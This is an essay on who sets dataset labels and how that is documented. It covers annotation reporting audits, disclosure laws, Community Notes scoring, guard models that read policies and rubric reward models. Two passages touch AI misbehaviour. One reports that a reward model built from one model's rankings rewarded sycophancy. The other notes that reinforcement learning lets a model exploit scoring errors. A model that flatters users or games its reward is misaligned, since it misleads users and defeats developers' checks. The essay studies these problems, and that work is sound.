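A hypothetical research team collects toxicity labels for 20,000 tweets. It recruits people who have experienced online harassment, tests them on several tweets it considers unambiguously toxic, and rejects anyone who doesn't label them all toxic. If the team documents this honestly, readers can see how it chose the annotators, even if they disagree with the policy. From the labels alone, they might notice only that the annotators agreed unusually well.

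Croissant, from MLCommons, is a format for documenting datasets that software can read. *A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI* (Jain, Akhtar and colleagues, 2024) describes its fields for the labelling process, the platform, the number of labels per item and annotators' demographics. The paper's example entry for DICES-350, a set of chatbot conversations rated for safety, breaks down the 104 raters by gender, generation and ethnicity. The format has no separate field for who decided what counts as unsafe.

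| Format | Purpose of the dataset | Funder | Definition or instructions | Annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datasheets | Yes | Yes | Only a description of the label | Who took part and their pay |
| Data statements (2018 version) | Why the creators chose these texts | No | No, but includes the guideline writers' backgrounds | Demographics and training |
| CrowdWorkSheets | Intended use | No | Exact instructions | Selection, demographics and pay |
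| Croissant's responsible AI fields | Intended uses | No | Description of the labelling process | Demographics, platform and labels per item |

None of the four has a question about the mandate of an outside body whose labels the dataset reuses, but the Croissant format could record the answer. Version 1.1, which MLCommons (2026) released in February, can record a dataset's history in detail. The *Croissant Format Specification* bases these records on PROV-O, a web standard with a way to state that one person or organisation acted on behalf of another. A dataset's creator could therefore record that a contractor labelled an item for a particular company, but the format doesn't require this.

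### What do researchers report?

In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) used a Gemini model to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers on natural language processing (NLP) published between 2018 and 2025. On a test set of 72 tasks, the model agreed with the researchers' final answers about as well as two people agreed with each other.

Papers stated where the annotators came from for 90.4% of the tasks and how many items they labelled for 86.0%, but the guidelines were available for only 34.1%, and papers mentioned annotator training for 18.7%. Most kinds of reporting improved over time, though their starting levels differed widely.

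| Detail reported | Tasks, 2018–2021 | Tasks, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Whether annotators received pay | 37.5% | 63.3% |
| A measure of agreement | 34.5% | 42.0% |
| Annotation guidelines available | 20.1% | 39.8% |
| Training | 12.9% | 21.0% |
| Annotators' gender | 1.0% | 8.3% |
| Annotators' age | 0.8% | 7.3% |
| Annotators' political orientation | 0.1% | 0.7% |

Political orientation appeared in only 15 of the 2,667 tasks. This count is rough because the test set had no examples of it to check the model against. Papers on subjective topics such as hate speech, where annotators' politics can matter, reported no more overall than other papers.

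The true rates may be even lower, because the researchers searched for papers that mention annotation in their titles or abstracts. But some authors may have taken a step without reporting it, and agreement can't be measured when only one person labelled each item.

In 2022, the Association for Computational Linguistics introduced a checklist that prompts authors to think about such details. Reporting had been rising before then and rose more slowly afterwards, so the audit offers no clear evidence that the checklist helped. It doesn't show that the checklist failed either, because authors may have started to change their habits after NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference, adopted a similar one in 2021.

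In their audit, Kunilovskaya and colleagues present a 2023 dataset of 15,000 online comments as a model of thorough reporting. Its creators describe the nationality, ethnicity, languages, gender and age of their 14 annotators. But they told the annotators to apply detailed guidelines instead of their own beliefs, so a reader would probably learn more from the guidelines than from the annotators' ages. The audit's categories cover whether guidelines are available, but not who wrote them or who funded the work.

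Definitions are often missing too. *Web(er) of Hate* (Wang, Caines and Hutchings, 2025) surveyed 135 datasets of hate speech and related abuse in 36 languages. It found no definition for 23 of them (17%), a borrowed one for 71 (53%), and one written by the dataset's creators for the other 41. A reader can trace a borrowed definition through its citation, but still has to find out who wrote it and why, as with the American encyclopedia definition used for tweets in Levantine Arabic. The survey found no information on annotators' demographics for 78 datasets, and found annotators' political leanings for only three.

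The survey argues that a universal definition wouldn't solve this, because any definition of hate speech emphasises some aspects and neglects others, depending on its writer's viewpoint. It calls for dataset creators to record their own assumptions and value judgements. That would document an institutional viewpoint more directly than demographics can, although people may not notice an assumption that all their colleagues share.

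In *CroissantMiner*, Arda, Yavuz and colleagues (2026) examined papers on popular datasets from Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI data and models. Of the 102 papers that people checked, 93% described how the labelling was done, but only 43% gave any annotator demographics. For 500 other papers, which only a model read, the figures were 85% and 30%.

Even a simple field such as "publisher" can be ambiguous. When several people checked it for each dataset, they agreed slightly less often than chance would predict. Some thought it meant the website that hosts the data, others the conference or journal where the paper appeared, and others the authors' employer. None of these is necessarily the organisation that set the labels.

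Documentation for the data used to test models has similar gaps. In *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?*, Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) audited the documentation of 11 text benchmarks and five collections of captioned images. All 16 documented where their content came from. Nine mentioned annotators, but none provided annotators' attributes in a form outsiders could inspect. Some of the gap is understandable, since the captioned images come largely from the web and may never have had annotators in the usual sense.

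A test's answer key also contains conventions that somebody chose. Nayeem and Rafiei took correct answers to DROP, a reading test, and changed only the spelling or the format of a date or time. The official scorer then counted 33% of them as exact matches, down from 100%. The estimate is imprecise (the 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from 36 to 92 percentage points), but a model could clearly lose marks for writing "19:00" when the key has "7 pm".

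### When a model writes the documentation

NeurIPS requires Croissant's responsible AI metadata with every dataset submitted in 2026. Many authors will probably ask a language model to write it. Arda and colleagues offer a tool that uses one to draft the metadata for people to check.

Their data suggests that human checking may not be enough. Claude Sonnet 4.5 drafted an entry for each field in their reference records, and at least three people then checked it. For ten papers, they repeated the process with drafts from GPT-5.4 and compared how well each model's output matched the two sets of records.

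| Model tested | Score against records drafted by Sonnet 4.5 | Score against records drafted by GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.67 | 0.93 |

Each model scored far higher against records that began as its own drafts. The reviewers had evidently left much of each draft in place, so a record checked by people can still reflect a model's judgement about what to include. The other models' scores changed by only 0.026 on average, which is reassuring about comparisons between those models but not about the records themselves.

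Gebru and colleagues opposed automated datasheets for a different reason. They wanted dataset creators to answer the questions by hand, starting before collecting any data, so that they would consider their choices while there was still time to change them.

### What do the law and government rules require?

California's AB 2013, in effect since 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI systems available to Californians to publish a summary of their training data. The summary must include the sources or owners of the datasets, whether the developer bought or licensed any, and when the data was collected. For labelled datasets, developers must also describe the types of labels. A phrase such as "preference rankings and safety categories" might satisfy that requirement.

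A reader would learn a labelling body's name if the developer listed it as a dataset's source or owner. If the developer commissioned the labels itself, the summary needn't identify the contractor or whoever wrote the guidelines. A classifier that only scores posts probably falls outside the law because it doesn't generate content.

In July 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which sets two "Unbiased AI Principles" for language models that US federal agencies buy. "Truth-seeking" requires models to answer factual questions accurately and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" bars developers from intentionally building partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

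The second principle is contested because the order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as its example of an ideological dogma and gives no example from the political right. It includes concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism under that heading. A guideline that told annotators to prefer answers mentioning systemic racism would therefore look like a breach, but it's less clear how an agency would treat a guideline that told them to mark such answers down. Supporters can reply that a government, like any customer, may decide what it wants to buy, but the right to choose a standard doesn't make that standard neutral.

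In December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies, issued memo M-26-04 explaining how to apply the principles. Agencies must obtain an acceptable use policy, a model, system or data card (a short technical summary), guidance for users and a way to report bad answers. They can also request more detail about training and evaluation. A data card could name the labellers and their guidelines, but the memo doesn't require this. The documents go to the purchasing agency, so the public may learn nothing new.

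The European Union's AI Act comes closest to requiring an account of labelling. Developers of high-risk systems, such as software for screening job applicants, must document where their data came from and how they selected and labelled it, and must examine it for possible biases. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others.

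Even then, this documentation will be for regulators, and ordinary content moderation isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses. A separate duty already requires developers of new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The official template covers the main sources of data, including data for later training stages, but has no section for annotation guidelines. A reader may learn that a company used a particular public dataset, but not who decided what its labels meant.

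### A provenance record for a PolitiFact dataset

A user of LIAR would learn little about PolitiFact from any of these disclosures, although most of the relevant facts are public. Suppose an engineer reduces LIAR's six ratings to two for a tool that adds context to misleading posts. A one-page record of the labels could look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Labelling body | PolitiFact, an American fact-checking newsroom. A Florida newspaper, the *Tampa Bay Times*, ran it during the period covered. The Poynter Institute has run it since 2018. |
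| Mandate | To test public statements and explain the evidence to readers. Nobody designed the verdicts as a sample of political speech or as training data. |
| Who decided | A reporter proposed each rating and a panel of editors settled it. The dataset contains only the final rating. |
| Selection rule | Editors chose checkable claims that seemed important and open to doubt. They aimed to cover all sides but checked the party in power more often. |
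| Verdict scale | Six levels from "true" to "pants on fire". A "true" statement must leave out nothing significant. |
| Recoding by the dataset's compiler | Wang (2017) merged in ratings of whether politicians had changed position: "full flop" became "false", "half flip" became "half true" and "no flip" became "true". |
| Recoding for this project | "True" and "mostly true" count as accurate. The other four ratings, including "half true", count as misleading, because the tool adds context and doesn't delete posts. |
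| Dates | Mostly 2007 to 2016. The dataset appeared in 2017, without dates for individual verdicts or any later corrections. |
| Known disputes | Republicans receive worse ratings on average, and researchers disagree about why. In one sample, a third of checks gave a single rating to several claims. Snopes rated about 30% of matching claims differently. |
| Unsuitable uses | Estimating how often each party lies; deleting posts automatically. |

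The record lets a user trace an individual label. For example, a "full flop" became "false" in LIAR and then "misleading" in the engineer's version, although PolitiFact had judged only whether the speaker had changed position. A user who knew this could remove such examples, or at least look for them.

It is also useful that the record shows individual dates are missing, because a user then knows that they would have to match the statements to PolitiFact's website before removing old verdicts.

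The disputes field is the hardest to fill in fairly, because whoever writes it chooses which critics to include. It helps to include only findings that would affect how someone uses the labels, not general accusations of bias. The engineer could also publish the list of sources so others can suggest additions.

### Privacy, trade secrets and actual use

The PolitiFact record contains no personal details about anyone who assigned a label. Recording annotators' demographics carries more risk of identifying them. In the 2023 dataset with 14 annotators, several categories in the published ethnic breakdown contain only one person. A colleague or client could probably work out who some of these people are, and might then connect them to an age group or a gender. The risk would be greater if a dataset on a divisive subject also listed political views.

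Díaz and colleagues warn dataset creators to guard against this, and Kunilovskaya and colleagues add that reporting standards shouldn't lead researchers to collect sensitive information they don't need. Broad categories reduce the risk but make the record less informative. When annotators apply a detailed rule, a creator can often describe the rule and who wrote it, and leave out most personal information about the annotators.

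Companies have reason to withhold labelling guidelines, which can show competitors how a company tunes its product and help abusive users avoid a filter. xAI, the AI company founded by Elon Musk, sued over AB 2013 in December 2025, arguing that the law would force it to give away trade secrets. These concerns apply more to detailed guidelines than to basic facts about who did the labelling. NVIDIA named both of its labelling companies and described its guidelines, whereas Jigsaw disclosed little about who labelled the data for Perspective.

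Documentation can also be wrong. Jigsaw's published definition of toxicity was narrower than the instructions its annotators received, so a researcher who copied it into a datasheet would have misdescribed the labels. In *TEDI*, Hutiri, Cimpoi and colleagues (2025) make a related distinction in their audit of 114 datasets containing human voices. They record whether a document mentions a practice, such as obtaining consent, and leave an auditor to judge separately whether the dataset meets an ethical standard.

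It is also uncertain whether documentation changes which datasets people choose or how they use them, and none of these audits measured this. Davidson and colleagues published their keyword method, definition and majority rule in 2017, and researchers still reused the tweets widely. Some of them may have read the description and decided that the data suited them, so the reuse alone doesn't prove that the documentation had no effect.

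An experiment could fairly easily test whether a provenance record changes how engineers use the labels. Researchers could give two groups of engineers the same PolitiFact data and the same task, but show only one group the provenance record. They could compare how the groups treat "half true", whether they remove the converted "full flop" ratings, and whether they warn users about the dates. A third group could receive the record in Croissant format with software that flags such problems automatically, since a busy engineer may respond to an on-screen warning but never open a separate document.

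## Which remedies reduce the influence of a single viewpoint, and at what cost?

Documentation can show an engineer whose judgement a label records, but it doesn't change that judgement. To reduce one organisation's influence, a developer can bring in other labellers, keep their differing labels instead of merging them, or write the rules in a text that people can read and edit instead of leaving them implicit in the labels. A developer can also measure how much a classifier's decisions depend on who labelled its training data.

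| Remedy | What it changes | Main cost | What it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politically balanced crowds | Who judges | Recruiting enough people from each side | Which items they see |
| Community Notes | Who judges and how their votes count | Most notes never appear, and others appear late | Claims on which the camps can't agree |
| Models of individual annotators | How labels are merged | Many labels per person, stored with an identifier | Who was in the annotator pool |
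| Guard models that read a policy | Where the definition is kept | Slower checks and misapplied rules | Who writes the policy |
| Rubric-based reward models | How a reward is built up | Scoring every answer on dozens of criteria | Who writes the criteria |
| Label-swap tests | Nothing, because they only measure | A second set of labels | Views that both labellers share |

### Politically balanced crowds

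Allen and colleagues had three fact-checkers research 207 articles, and asked 1,128 Americans recruited online to rate the same articles from their headlines and opening sentences. They averaged the ratings of small panels with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans. The panels' averages correlated with the fact-checkers' average about as well as the fact-checkers' ratings correlated with one another, and predicted with high accuracy whether most of the fact-checkers had rated an article true.

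This is a good result for people who did no research, although the fact-checkers disagreed so often that they set a modest standard. Other studies of crowds have had mixed results. *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022) describes one study in which a large enough panel of informed crowd workers outperformed three expert journalists, and another in which crowd workers did worse than professionals even with help from algorithms.

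Balancing a panel works when the two sides make opposite mistakes, because averaging cancels them. It can also give weight to a false claim. Suppose a false story flatters one party, and 90% of that party's opponents recognise it as false but only 40% of its supporters do. Members of a balanced panel will call it false 65% of the time, so most large panels will get it right. If only 5% of supporters recognise it as false, the figure drops to 47.5% and most large panels will get it wrong. A panel of only opponents would have done better on this story, but it would probably do worse on a false story that flattered its own side. A developer who doesn't know in advance which side will be wrong has reason to accept the errors of a balanced panel to avoid those of a one-sided panel.

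Allen and colleagues also found that people who preferred the Democratic Party agreed with the fact-checkers more. Adding Republicans to a mostly Democratic crowd would therefore tend to lower its agreement with the fact-checkers. The drop could mean that the crowd has become less accurate or that it no longer shares a political leaning with the fact-checkers. The comparison can't distinguish between these explanations because it uses the fact-checkers' judgments as the benchmark.

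Balancing the panel doesn't affect which items its members see, so any bias in how Facebook picked the 207 articles would have remained. The method also needs a known political divide. Equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans make sense for American election news, but they don't guarantee balance on a dispute between India and Pakistan.

### How Community Notes scores a note

Community Notes, which Twitter launched in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch, doesn't ask the people who write and rate notes about their politics. At first, the system approved a note if at least 84% of its ratings were "helpful", which meant that an organised group could push its own notes through. Wojcik and colleagues, who worked at Twitter, replaced this rule with a statistical method called matrix factorisation. It predicts the rating that user *u* gives to note *n*, where 1 means helpful and 0 means unhelpful:

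predicted rating = μ + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ.

Here μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, and *i*ᵤ is how generous this user is. The user's viewpoint is *f*ᵤ and the note's slant is *f*ₙ, so their product is positive when the two match. The remaining term, *i*ₙ, is the note's score. It measures how helpful people found the note beyond what their viewpoints and generosity explain. The system works out all these values from the ratings by minimising the following quantity, added up over every rating:

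(rating − predicted rating)² + 0.15(*i*ᵤ² + *i*ₙ² + μ²) + 0.03(*f*ᵤ² + *f*ₙ²).

The last two terms penalise large values. Because the penalty is five times as heavy on the *i* terms as on the *f* terms, the system attributes a note's popularity to viewpoint whenever possible. In the 2022 version, a note counted as helpful if it scored at least 0.40 and as not helpful if it scored −0.08 or less. Notes in between were marked "needs more ratings".

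As an example, take ten raters whom the system has already placed in two opposing camps, with viewpoints of +1 and −1. They are equally generous (*i*ᵤ = 0), and μ is 0.3. Minimising the formula for a single note gives these scores:

| "Helpful" ratings from camp A | "Helpful" ratings from camp B | Share helpful | Old 84% rule | Score *i*ₙ | New status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | No raters | 100% | Shown | 0.11 | Needs more ratings |
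| 9 of 9 | 0 of 1 | 90% | Shown | 0.17 | Needs more ratings |
| 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 80% | Not shown | 0.43 | Helpful |

Only the note with the lowest share of helpful ratings passes, because it is the only one both camps liked. Unanimous support from camp A counts for little because the formula attributes most of that support to the camp's shared viewpoint.

The 2022 version then ran a second time without raters whose early ratings had matched the provisional outcome less than 66% of the time, and without the ratings of people who had written poor notes. This removed about half the raters and half the ratings. This filter keeps out vandals, but it also reduces the influence of people who often dissent for good reasons. The system also used only one dimension of viewpoint, because a second added little to its predictions. A note that divided people along some other line, such as nationality,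 could therefore appear to have broad agreement.

Wojcik and colleagues tested the notes on Twitter users who weren't contributors. In a survey in December 2021, people who saw notes chosen by matrix factorisation were 41% less likely to agree with a misleading tweet than people who saw no note. For notes chosen by the 84% rule, the reduction was 22%. Twitter used that survey to choose among algorithms, so the 41% figure is probably partly due to luck. In a second survey, in April 2022, the reduction for matrix factorisation was 26%, though that survey included some notes that scored too low to be shown publicly.

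Notes selected for agreement between camps can still appeal more to one party than the other. Nearly 80% of Democrats found the selected notes helpful, compared with close to half of Republicans. Matrix factorisation narrowed the gap, raising perceived helpfulness by about three percentage points among Democrats and ten among Republicans relative to the other selection methods.

### What Community Notes leaves unlabelled

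The notes that appear seem to be accurate. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that in one study of notes about COVID-19 vaccines, 97% were entirely accurate. But *Needs More Ratings* (2026) cites earlier research in which 91% of posts with a proposed note never showed one, and notes historically became visible after about 80% of a post's engagement had taken place.

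A post may lack a note because it is accurate, because few people saw it, or because the two camps disagreed about it. An engineer who trains a classifier on the notes and labels all such posts "not misleading" will teach it to accept falsehoods that one camp defends. Leaving these posts out would be safer, but the classifier would then learn little about the most divisive claims.

One camp can also block a note more easily than it can get one approved. Columbia Journalism Review describes a note that corrected a claim about Jacqueline Kennedy and reached "helpful" status in about three hours. The account behind the claim then asked more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate the note as not helpful. After about a day, the note was back to "needs more ratings". Ordinary ratings alone might have had the same effect, but the Tow Center, a journalism research group, found at least twenty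 similar appeals by that channel and another.

Since September 2025, X has let AI programs propose notes, while people still decide which ones appear. Miller and colleagues, who work on Community Notes, measured the results over four weeks in June 2026. X's own program, Community Writer, produced 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those rated helpful. On posts where someone else also proposed a note, Community Writer was first 60% of the time. X reports that the number of helpful notes per day has grown 86% since just before AI writers arrived, so these programs have reduced the shortage and the delay.

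AI note writers have also concentrated the writing of notes in one company. In September 2026, six accounts run by X wrote 55% of all helpful notes and over 90% of all AI notes, according to DiResta (2026), in *Briefing*. Human ratings still limit which notes appear. In June, those accounts drafted about 240,000 notes, of which about 3,600 earned a helpful rating. But raters can approve only the notes that are proposed, and X's software now has a large influence on which ones are.

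Community Writer first predicts which posts are likely to earn a helpful note, and passes only 17% of its largest feed of candidate posts on to the writing stage. The full feed includes 73% of the posts on which human-written notes were rated helpful, while the filtered feed includes 56%. The filter presumably drops some posts that divide the camps, since these seldom earn a helpful note. One of the note-writing models has also had extra training on what raters found helpful, which could make its notes more accurate, more agreeable or both.

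People still write notes on posts that the AI misses. Of the posts with a helpful note in June, 30% had no AI proposal, while 42% had notes only from AI. In an outside field test, *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), 13% of the AI writer's notes reached helpful status, compared with 18% of human notes. However, the AI notes tended to arrive later and so collected fewer ratings. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) describes Collaborative Notes, a feature X introduced in February 2026 in which its chatbot Grok drafts a note and human contributors suggest changes.

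### Predicting each annotator

Community Notes relies on agreement and leaves disagreements unresolved. Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2022), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, kept the disagreement by training one shared network with a separate output to predict each annotator's label. If the outputs for ten annotators split seven to three, the developer sees that split instead of a single "toxic" label.

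Taking the majority of these predictions worked as well as or better than training a model on merged labels, on all seven tasks the researchers tested. The predicted splits also showed more accurately how much people had disagreed. A platform could use them to send contested posts to a moderator and handle the clear cases automatically. But the model needs a substantial number of labels from each annotator to learn that person's habits, and many public datasets don't identify who gave which label.

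*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Lam and colleagues, 2022) lets the developer choose whose predicted judgement counts. The developer specifies a jury, such as half women and half men, and the system draws matching annotators from the dataset, predicts how each would label the post and combines the answers. The earlier post that divided groups A and B would probably be labelled "not toxic" if most annotators in the pool belonged to group B. A jury split equally between the two groups and drawn from the same pool would more often call it toxic, without any new labelling. When practitioners designed their own juries in a field test, their choices changed 14% of the classifications.

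*Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) gives reasons to doubt that six Black jurors can speak for Black people in general, though the word "jury" suggests they can. The researchers combined five datasets in which 2,614 American annotators had rated texts for qualities such as offensiveness, politeness and safety. They trained copies of Meta's Llama 3 to predict individual ratings. Some copies received only the text, while others also received the annotator's demographics (age, gender, race and education), an identifying number, or both.

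For annotators already in the training data, demographic details improved the predictions a little, and each annotator's identifying number improved them much more. Using both made no substantial difference compared with using the number alone. For new annotators, neither helped noticeably.

The small gain from demographics came mainly from annotators whose combination of traits was unique in the test data. If only one annotator fits the description "Hispanic woman, 40 to 44, college degree", a model can use it to identify that individual. There was no consistent gain for common combinations, which should have been the most informative about groups.

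A developer who asks for six Black jurors therefore gets predictions for six particular people in the dataset, and those predictions may not apply well to anyone else. Groups may still differ. The study left out political views, and Orlikowski and colleagues mention related work on sexism in which attitudes towards the subject mattered more than demographics. By contrast, a 2023 study they cite found that demographics improved predictions and annotators' ID numbers made them worse. Which kind of information helps more may depend on the dataset and the type of model.

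Some researchers go further and tailor the filter to each user. *Who Decides What Is Harmful?* (Gajewska, Wawer and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that learns each person's tolerance for ten features of a text, such as insults, violence and dehumanising language. If a user flags a mildly violent post, the filter lowers that user's threshold for violence. It relies partly on population averages until the user has rated about 100 items. It was up to 32% more accurate at predicting what individuals would flag than filters without personal profiles.

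Personal filters avoid some arguments about a common standard, because a user who tolerates swearing can allow it without imposing that preference on anyone else. But they can't settle what a platform should delete for everybody. They also still depend on a language model's ratings of how violent or insulting each text is, to which the filter applies the user's threshold.

### Guard models that read a policy

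Some guard models can apply a policy supplied with each request instead of built-in categories, so a platform can change a rule by editing a sentence rather than relabelling thousands of posts.

*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of telling a model what a platform wants, giving it written instructions and showing it posts that the platform had already moderated. The researchers tested both on posts from Bluesky, a social network whose policy is about 3,000 words long, compared with about 26,000 for Meta's. Two of them labelled each post under Bluesky's categories, and a third settled disagreements.

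On 1,000 random posts, Google's Gemini 3.5 reached an F1 score of 0.60 with instructions and 0.59 with examples. Bluesky's own moderation system scored 0.22. Gemini's two scores are effectively tied, because only about 27 of the posts were unsafe and one more correct detection would raise the score by about 0.02.

Instructions were much cheaper than examples, which nearly tripled the cost of using Gemini and made an open model, Gemma 4, take over six times as long to process each post. The examples also reflect the habits of whoever moderated them. The researchers judged about 16% of the posts that Bluesky had flagged to be safe, so a model that copied Bluesky's decisions would repeat what the researchers considered mistakes. Instructions avoid this if they match what the platform wants.

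Bluesky doesn't publish the detailed rules that its human moderators apply, so Majumdar and colleagues used the rules of Hive, the company whose software assigns some of Bluesky's labels. Detailed rules roughly halved the share of posts that models flagged and brought it closer to the human rate.

Even a detailed policy leaves room for interpretation, so it can't remove the influence of the model or person applying it. Given the same text, Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 usually agreed, but Gemma labelled a crude insult aimed at Christ and the reader as intolerance, while Qwen labelled it as rudeness. When two researchers reviewed such disagreements and chose the better decision, their own agreement was only fair (a kappa of 0.27).

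Not every guard model can switch policies. With Bluesky's policy in its prompt, Llama Guard 4 scored 0.24 on the random posts, while the general-purpose Llama 4 model scored 0.44 with the same policy. Training on Meta's own categories seems to have made the guard model less able to follow other organisations' categories.

Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) set a harder test of policy reading in *SafePyramid*. They wrote 3,000 policies for 1,000 conversations with chatbots and asked models to list every rule that a conversation broke. At the easiest level, the rules were independent. The middle level added exceptions and conditions, such as a rule that applies only if a user mentions a deadline. At the hardest level, the policies used invented concepts, so a model couldn't rely on familiar ideas of harm.

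| Model | Independent rules | Exceptions and conditions | Invented concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard (120 billion parameters), whole policy | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

The percentages count only lists with no rule missing and none added, so they understate the models' accuracy on individual rules. The policies have about 16 rules at the easiest level, 29 at the middle one and 33 at the hardest. If errors are independent, GPT-5.5's scores imply it judged about 96% of individual rules correctly at the first two levels and 94% at the hardest. Much of its decline therefore comes from longer policies.

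The guard model seems to have had a different problem, difficulty applying a whole policy at once, since it did far better on exceptions when the researchers gave it one rule at a time with the relevant context. Checking rules separately is a practical remedy, but a policy with 29 rules then needs 29 checks. Newer models probably do better than GPT-5.5. The benchmark's own labels are also a problem, because language models wrote its policies and voted on the correct answers, while human experts reviewed only a sample.

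### Rewards with visible parts

An ordinary reward model gives an answer one score and no reasons, so a preference that crept in from the labels is hard to find. A rubric-based reward model scores the answer on separate written criteria and adds up the results:

reward = *w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*s*ₖ,

where each *s* is the answer's score on one criterion and each *w* is the weight of that criterion.

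Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, built such a model from Anthropic's published constitution for Claude, which describes how the company wants its chatbot to behave. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to turn the constitution into 329 criteria and worked with 89 of them. Three open models then ranked possible answers using the constitution as a guide, and the researchers calculated the weights that best reproduced each model's rankings.

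The constitution discourages sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear, but the reward based on Gemma's rankings gave sycophancy a positive weight. The weight was close to zero for Qwen and negative for OpenAI's GPT-OSS, so this failure affected one of the three models. In a made-up example, a user asks for an opinion on a poem. A candid answer scores 4 for accuracy and 0 for sycophancy, while a flattering one scores 3 for each. If the accuracy weight is 1, the flattering answer gets the higher reward whenever the sycophancy weight is above 1/3.

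| Weight for sycophancy | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| +0.4 | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| 0 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| −0.4 | 4.0 | 1.8 |

Because the weight is visible, a developer can correct it without collecting new labels. Gaebler and colleagues did this mainly by increasing the penalty. Models trained with the new reward rated the same text more consistently whether the user claimed to like or dislike it, though a small gap remained. The researchers got similar results when they recalculated the weights so that no undesirable behaviour could have a positive weight.

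Another experiment tested whether a rubric can keep out bias deliberately added to the labels. The model had to recommend one of two jobs, and the researchers altered more and more of the preference labels to favour gender stereotypes. Ordinary reward models passed the bias on to GPT-OSS, which then gave stereotyped advice about films as well. With rubric-based rewards, the recommendations hardly changed. The rubric had a criterion for treating people differently by gender but none for which gender should get which job, so the reward model had little way to learn the stereotype.

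The same restriction could also make it hard for the reward model to learn a valuable quality that annotators reasonably prefer but the rubric omits. A language model scores the answers on every criterion, and its own leanings may affect the scores. Scoring is also laborious, because to detect sycophancy the grader has to compare the answer with new answers to altered versions of the question. In these experiments, the models learned from the best of a fixed set of answers. Reinforcement learning, in which a model keeps searching for higher scores, would give it more opportunity to exploit errors in the scoring.

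### Swapping the labels

A developer may not need any of these remedies if another organisation's labels would lead to nearly the same decisions. To check this with a label-swap test, the developer trains two classifiers on the same items, each with a different organisation's labels, then runs both on new posts and counts the decisions that differ. Pofcher and colleagues in effect ran this kind of test when they trained three separate Llama models on labels from Republicans, Democrats and independents.

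Suppose the two classifiers give these results on 10,000 posts:

| | B's classifier flags the post | B's classifier doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| A's classifier flags the post | 300 | 200 |
| A's classifier doesn't | 100 | 9,400 |

Switching labellers changes the decision on 300 posts. That is 3% of all posts, but half of the 600 that at least one of the two classifiers flags.

Some of the 300 changes would have happened anyway, because no two training runs with different annotators give identical results. The developer can estimate how many by training a third classifier on labels from other annotators at body A. Breaking the results down by subject also helps.

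| Subject | Posts | Decisions changed by switching to body B | Decisions changed by using other annotators at body A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 500 | 90 (18%) | 10 (2%) |
| Everything else | 9,500 | 210 (2.2%) | 110 (1.2%) |
| Total | 10,000 | 300 (3%) | 120 (1.2%) |

The switch therefore accounts for roughly 180 changes beyond ordinary variation, 80 of them in the 5% of posts about immigration. The developer could have a moderator review the 90 disputed immigration posts and let the classifier handle most of the rest.

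A useful report on a change of policy would count the individual decisions that changed, because totals don't show how many did. When Majumdar and colleagues replaced Llama Guard's own policy with Bluesky's, the share of random posts the model flagged fell from 11.54% to 7.49%. At least 4.05% of its decisions must have changed, but the figure could be as high as 19.03% if the model flagged entirely different posts under each policy.

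The main expense is the second set of labels. Fact-checkers' archives overlap too little to supply one, so the developer would usually have to pay body B to relabel the training data. It costs much less to give a policy-reading model two policies and compare its answers, but this tests the written rules, not how people apply them. The two definitions of antisemitism would be good candidates.

The result also depends largely on which second body is chosen. In *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026) had annotators label the same images under five policies, and the share labelled unsafe ranged from 0% to 59%. They deliberately made the most permissive and most restrictive policies strange (one banned images of kissing), so the range shows what is possible, not how much real platforms differ. Two newsrooms with the same outlook, by contrast, could produce almost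 no changes and give false reassurance. Even a well-chosen comparison can't establish which body is right.

### Who picks the jury or writes the policy?

In all these remedies, somebody's choice affects the outcome. A platform decides which jurors to include, a company writes the policy that a guard model reads, and engineers at X decided how heavily to penalise each term in the Community Notes formula. Critics can fairly object that the remedies replace one institutional viewpoint with another.

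Gaebler and colleagues could move their models across a range of political leanings comparable to that of existing chatbots by raising the reward for conservative arguments and lowering the reward for liberal ones by the same amount. The change carried over to political topics that weren't in the training data. A developer could use this control to correct an unwanted slant or add one. The researchers point out that an interpretable reward doesn't settle whose values a model should reflect.

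The objection is weaker where outsiders can inspect the choice. Critics can dispute a published weight of +0.4 for sycophancy, but they would struggle even to notice the same preference spread across 40,000 comparisons. Developers can also run a label-swap test on the choice itself, checking how often two reasonable juries give different answers. If the juries differ on 1% of posts, their exact make-up hardly matters on most subjects, but if they differ on 14%, as in the jury learning field test, it deserves public debate.

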